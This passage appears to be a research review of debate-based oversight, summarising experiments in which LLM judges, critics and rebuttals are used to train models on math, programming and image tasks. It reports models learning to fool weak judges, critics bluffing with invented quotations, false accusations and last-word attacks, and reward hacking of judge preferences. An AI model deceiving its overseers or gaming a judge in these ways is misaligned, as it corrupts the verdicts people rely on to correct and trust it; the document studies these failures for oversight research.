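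In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, in order, and always types the one on top of the pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The model assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left from the first seven, which gives 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, so the correct total is 704. The solution included the remark that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob, and the judge accepted 128.

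With a real critic, the judge was more likely to catch this. About two-thirds of the way through training with debate, one solution gave an expression's minimum as a value that the variables could never produce. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that an equation needed three positive roots but had only one real root at that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution.

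Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies that involve no critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions. This was no substitute for criticism, because the model learned to fool the judge even faster than in the baseline. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### The same training with a weaker judge

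Kenton and colleagues then changed only the judge, turning off its private reasoning and telling it to reply in fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They expected this judge to depend more on the debaters and gain more from a longer debate. To test this, they added a rebuttal, in which the writer of the solution answers the critic.

| Training method | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
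|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Reliability fell steadily | Reliability fell fastest |
| With a critic | Reliability held up much longer | Better than the judge alone, but much less reliable than the standard judge |
| With a critic and a rebuttal | No better than with a critic | Best of the three |

The rebuttal made up for much of what the weakened judge had lost, so the model trained by that judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge and a critic.

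This is some of the best evidence that the value of debate depends on the judge's capability. With the same model, problems and rules, adding a rebuttal helped the weaker judge but not the stronger one. Kenton and colleagues explain this as something close to a ceiling effect, because the critic had already kept the standard judge reliable and there was little decline left for a rebuttal to prevent. But a judge that can work through the mathematics itself may also give less weight to a rebuttal, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

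Two judges are too few to show how the benefit changes with capability. It might fall gradually as judges improve, or stay constant up to some threshold and then vanish. It might also rise before it falls, since the weakened judge still gained from debate and so was above any minimum capability a judge needs to benefit. Kenton and colleagues also gave no peak accuracies for the weakened judge, so it is hard to compare how much the critic itself helped each judge.

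Removing the judge's private reasoning made it worse at following arguments about math problems, as well as at solving them. It also widened the capability gap between the judge and the model it was training, because that model stayed the same.

The critic also behaved differently against the weakened judge, mostly bluffing by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the writer had misread the question, often in capital letters. The critic easily swayed the judge until the writer could reply. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look closely at a derivative in a correct solution. The writer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge approved the solution.

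Bluffing may help explain why rebuttals mattered here but had no measurable effect in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. The critics in those experiments were untrained and free to agree with a good answer, so they probably made fewer false accusations that needed rebutting.

### Critics that mislead the judge

Training also rewards a critic when the judge mistakenly sides with it. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the verdicts are useless for training.

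Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, but the model's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The drawback of word limits is that some mistakes are too subtle to explain in 100 words.

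Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One set of instructions told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did and behaved the same way under both sets of instructions, because conceding lowers the critic's reward.

The same pressure can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, it soon learned during training to ignore these instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was only prompted to deceive.

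Even a critic with the right incentives had trouble persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may stick too closely to its first impression, which would be own-knowledge judging, or that its verdicts may be too noisy to learn from. They didn't test which explanation is correct.

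The scoring rule may have made persuasion harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in a right answer. A judge that accepts the critic's objection may therefore have to solve the problem itself, losing the benefit of checking only one small point.

### Better answers from a worse judge

In a smaller 2026 experiment, another group trained debaters on mathematics problems and found that critics misled the judge while the solutions improved. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was either another copy of Qwen or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. As in the previous study, the researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers.

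With the Llama judge, training with debate led to more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training with the true answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results. This was probably a ceiling effect, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. The comparison is limited because each method was run only once, and because the stronger judge was as capable as the debaters, so changing the judge also removed the capability gap.

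The critics learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional terms. In the longer version of the debate, they learned to first say that a solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the final speech, when the other side could no longer reply. After about 50 steps of training, the Llama judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The Qwen judge made the same mistake, but later and less often.

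The solutions could still improve because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and favoured those that received more reward than the average. Suppose the judge approves only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects 90% of right solutions, but a right solution still receives five times as much reward as a wrong one on average. A judge's accuracy therefore only partly indicates how well it can train a model. But nobody could use that judge's verdict to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

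Kenton and colleagues, whose critics did less damage, point to a difference in how hard the problems were for the models. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers limited how long it could reason. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. The word limits probably mattered too.

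Lechner and colleagues show theoretically that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge, and they define a cooperative version of the procedure.

### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing the models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then worked out what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts the judge scored highest, with more attempts standing in for more training. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to give its verdict in one word, without reasoning first.

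The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Showing the judge a critique of each solution prevented this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. The group warns that its method could miss a small benefit, because the estimates become noisier as the choice of critique becomes more selective.

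A follow-up analysis compared two ways of using many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the judge's score less noisy.

Choosing the strongest critique did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the critic was just able to find a test case that breaks the program. One program relied on a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. In a weak critique, the critic tried a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a line and wrongly calculated the answer as 6, which is also what the formula gives. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated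 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

The true answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong number. A judge that must answer in one word has no room to check the calculation, so the critique probably won because it named a specific failure.

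Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the model were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. The two findings could both be right, because choosing among 20 solutions from an unchanged model applies much less pressure than a full training run, which gives the model time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only under more pressure than they applied.

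They also varied the judge's capability on the programming questions by letting it reason before each verdict. Accuracy rose noticeably only when there was no critic, so the gain from debate shrank. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues gave the same debates to a stronger judge, its score rose without the critic but hardly changed with it. In both experiments, the critic seems to have provided something a better judge could partly work out alone. The programming experiment used only ten questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

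### Training the judge

The judge stayed fixed in all of these training experiments, so debate's advantage might come from protecting a judge that hasn't learned to handle persuasion. A 2026 experiment with images, which updates the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, tested this by training the judge as well.

The judge, a small neural network, sees only four of the 36 cells in each image. In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks all four cells. In debate, that player picks two, and an opponent picks the other two to make the judge doubt the answer. The players are search programs rather than language models. They have access to the whole image and calculate which choice will most affect the judge.

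The first judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then not trained further. The researchers varied the players' strength with quantilizers, which pick at random from a player's best *k* options. Players get weaker as *k* grows, from always making their best move when *k* is one to moving at random when *k* covers every option.

Across six sets of images, the share of correct answers fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points as the consultant went from random to perfect play. A perfect consultant can search for the rare group of cells that makes a wrong answer look certain. In debate, where each player has an opponent, accuracy stayed within about four points of its level under random play. With perfect players, debate was more accurate than consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

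Much of that lead came from the strongest consultants' poor results. With each procedure at its best strength, debate led by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Limiting how hard the consultant searched therefore worked almost as well as adding an opponent.

The researchers then trained new judges separately for each procedure on the cells that the players actually chose, using the true labels to correct the judges. The table shows how often the first player named the right answer, with both players at full strength and two turns of debate.

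| Images | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Frozen | 90.4% | 95.2% | 4.8 points |
| Handwritten digits | Trained | 94.4% | 93.4% | −1.0 points |
| Clothing, altered to be harder | Frozen | 50.6% | 73.3% | 22.7 points |
| Clothing, altered to be harder | Trained | 75.5% | 75.4% | −0.1 points |

Debate lost its lead over consultancy. On the clothing images, training the judge raised consultancy by about 25 points and debate by only two. Under other scoring rules, the best debate result on these two sets was 0.8 points ahead of consultancy, which could easily be chance. On a third set, photographs of animals and vehicles, debate led by about one point, which the researchers estimate wasn't significant either. Debates with four turns did much worse than those with two, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

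Another difference that could affect the comparison is that only the trained judges in the table could see the answer the first player had named. When the researchers hid that answer from trained judges too, they were still more accurate on the digits with consultancy (95.8%) than with debate (92.3%).

Trained judges nearly always accepted the consultant's named answer when they could see it. Accepting it was usually correct, because the consultant names whichever answer will score highest with the judge. Training penalised the judge for believing false answers that the cells could expose, so a false answer usually scored lower than the true one.

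Arnesen and colleagues also found that debate had only a small lead once their trained judge could read a case for each side. In both experiments, the exchange between opponents helped little when the judge had been prepared for persuasion.

But the image experiment is a poor test of argument. Its judges lack evidence because they see only a ninth of the picture, and the players can show cells but can't explain anything. Letting the players attach a one-bit message to each cell made almost no difference. The researchers think debate may do more for judges that have all the evidence but can't work through it, as with a long proof. Debate was also at a disadvantage because half the cells the judge saw came from a player trying to lower the judge's confidence in the answer.

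Training the judge also requires true labels, which are missing for the tasks that debate is meant for. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and hope that its skill carries over to the rest. The mathematics experiments could test whether it does. If a judge trained on solutions from successive stages of training stayed reliable without a critic on new kinds of problem, the critic would mainly have made up for the judge's lack of such training. If the judge still became unreliable, that would be better evidence that it needs an opponent's help.
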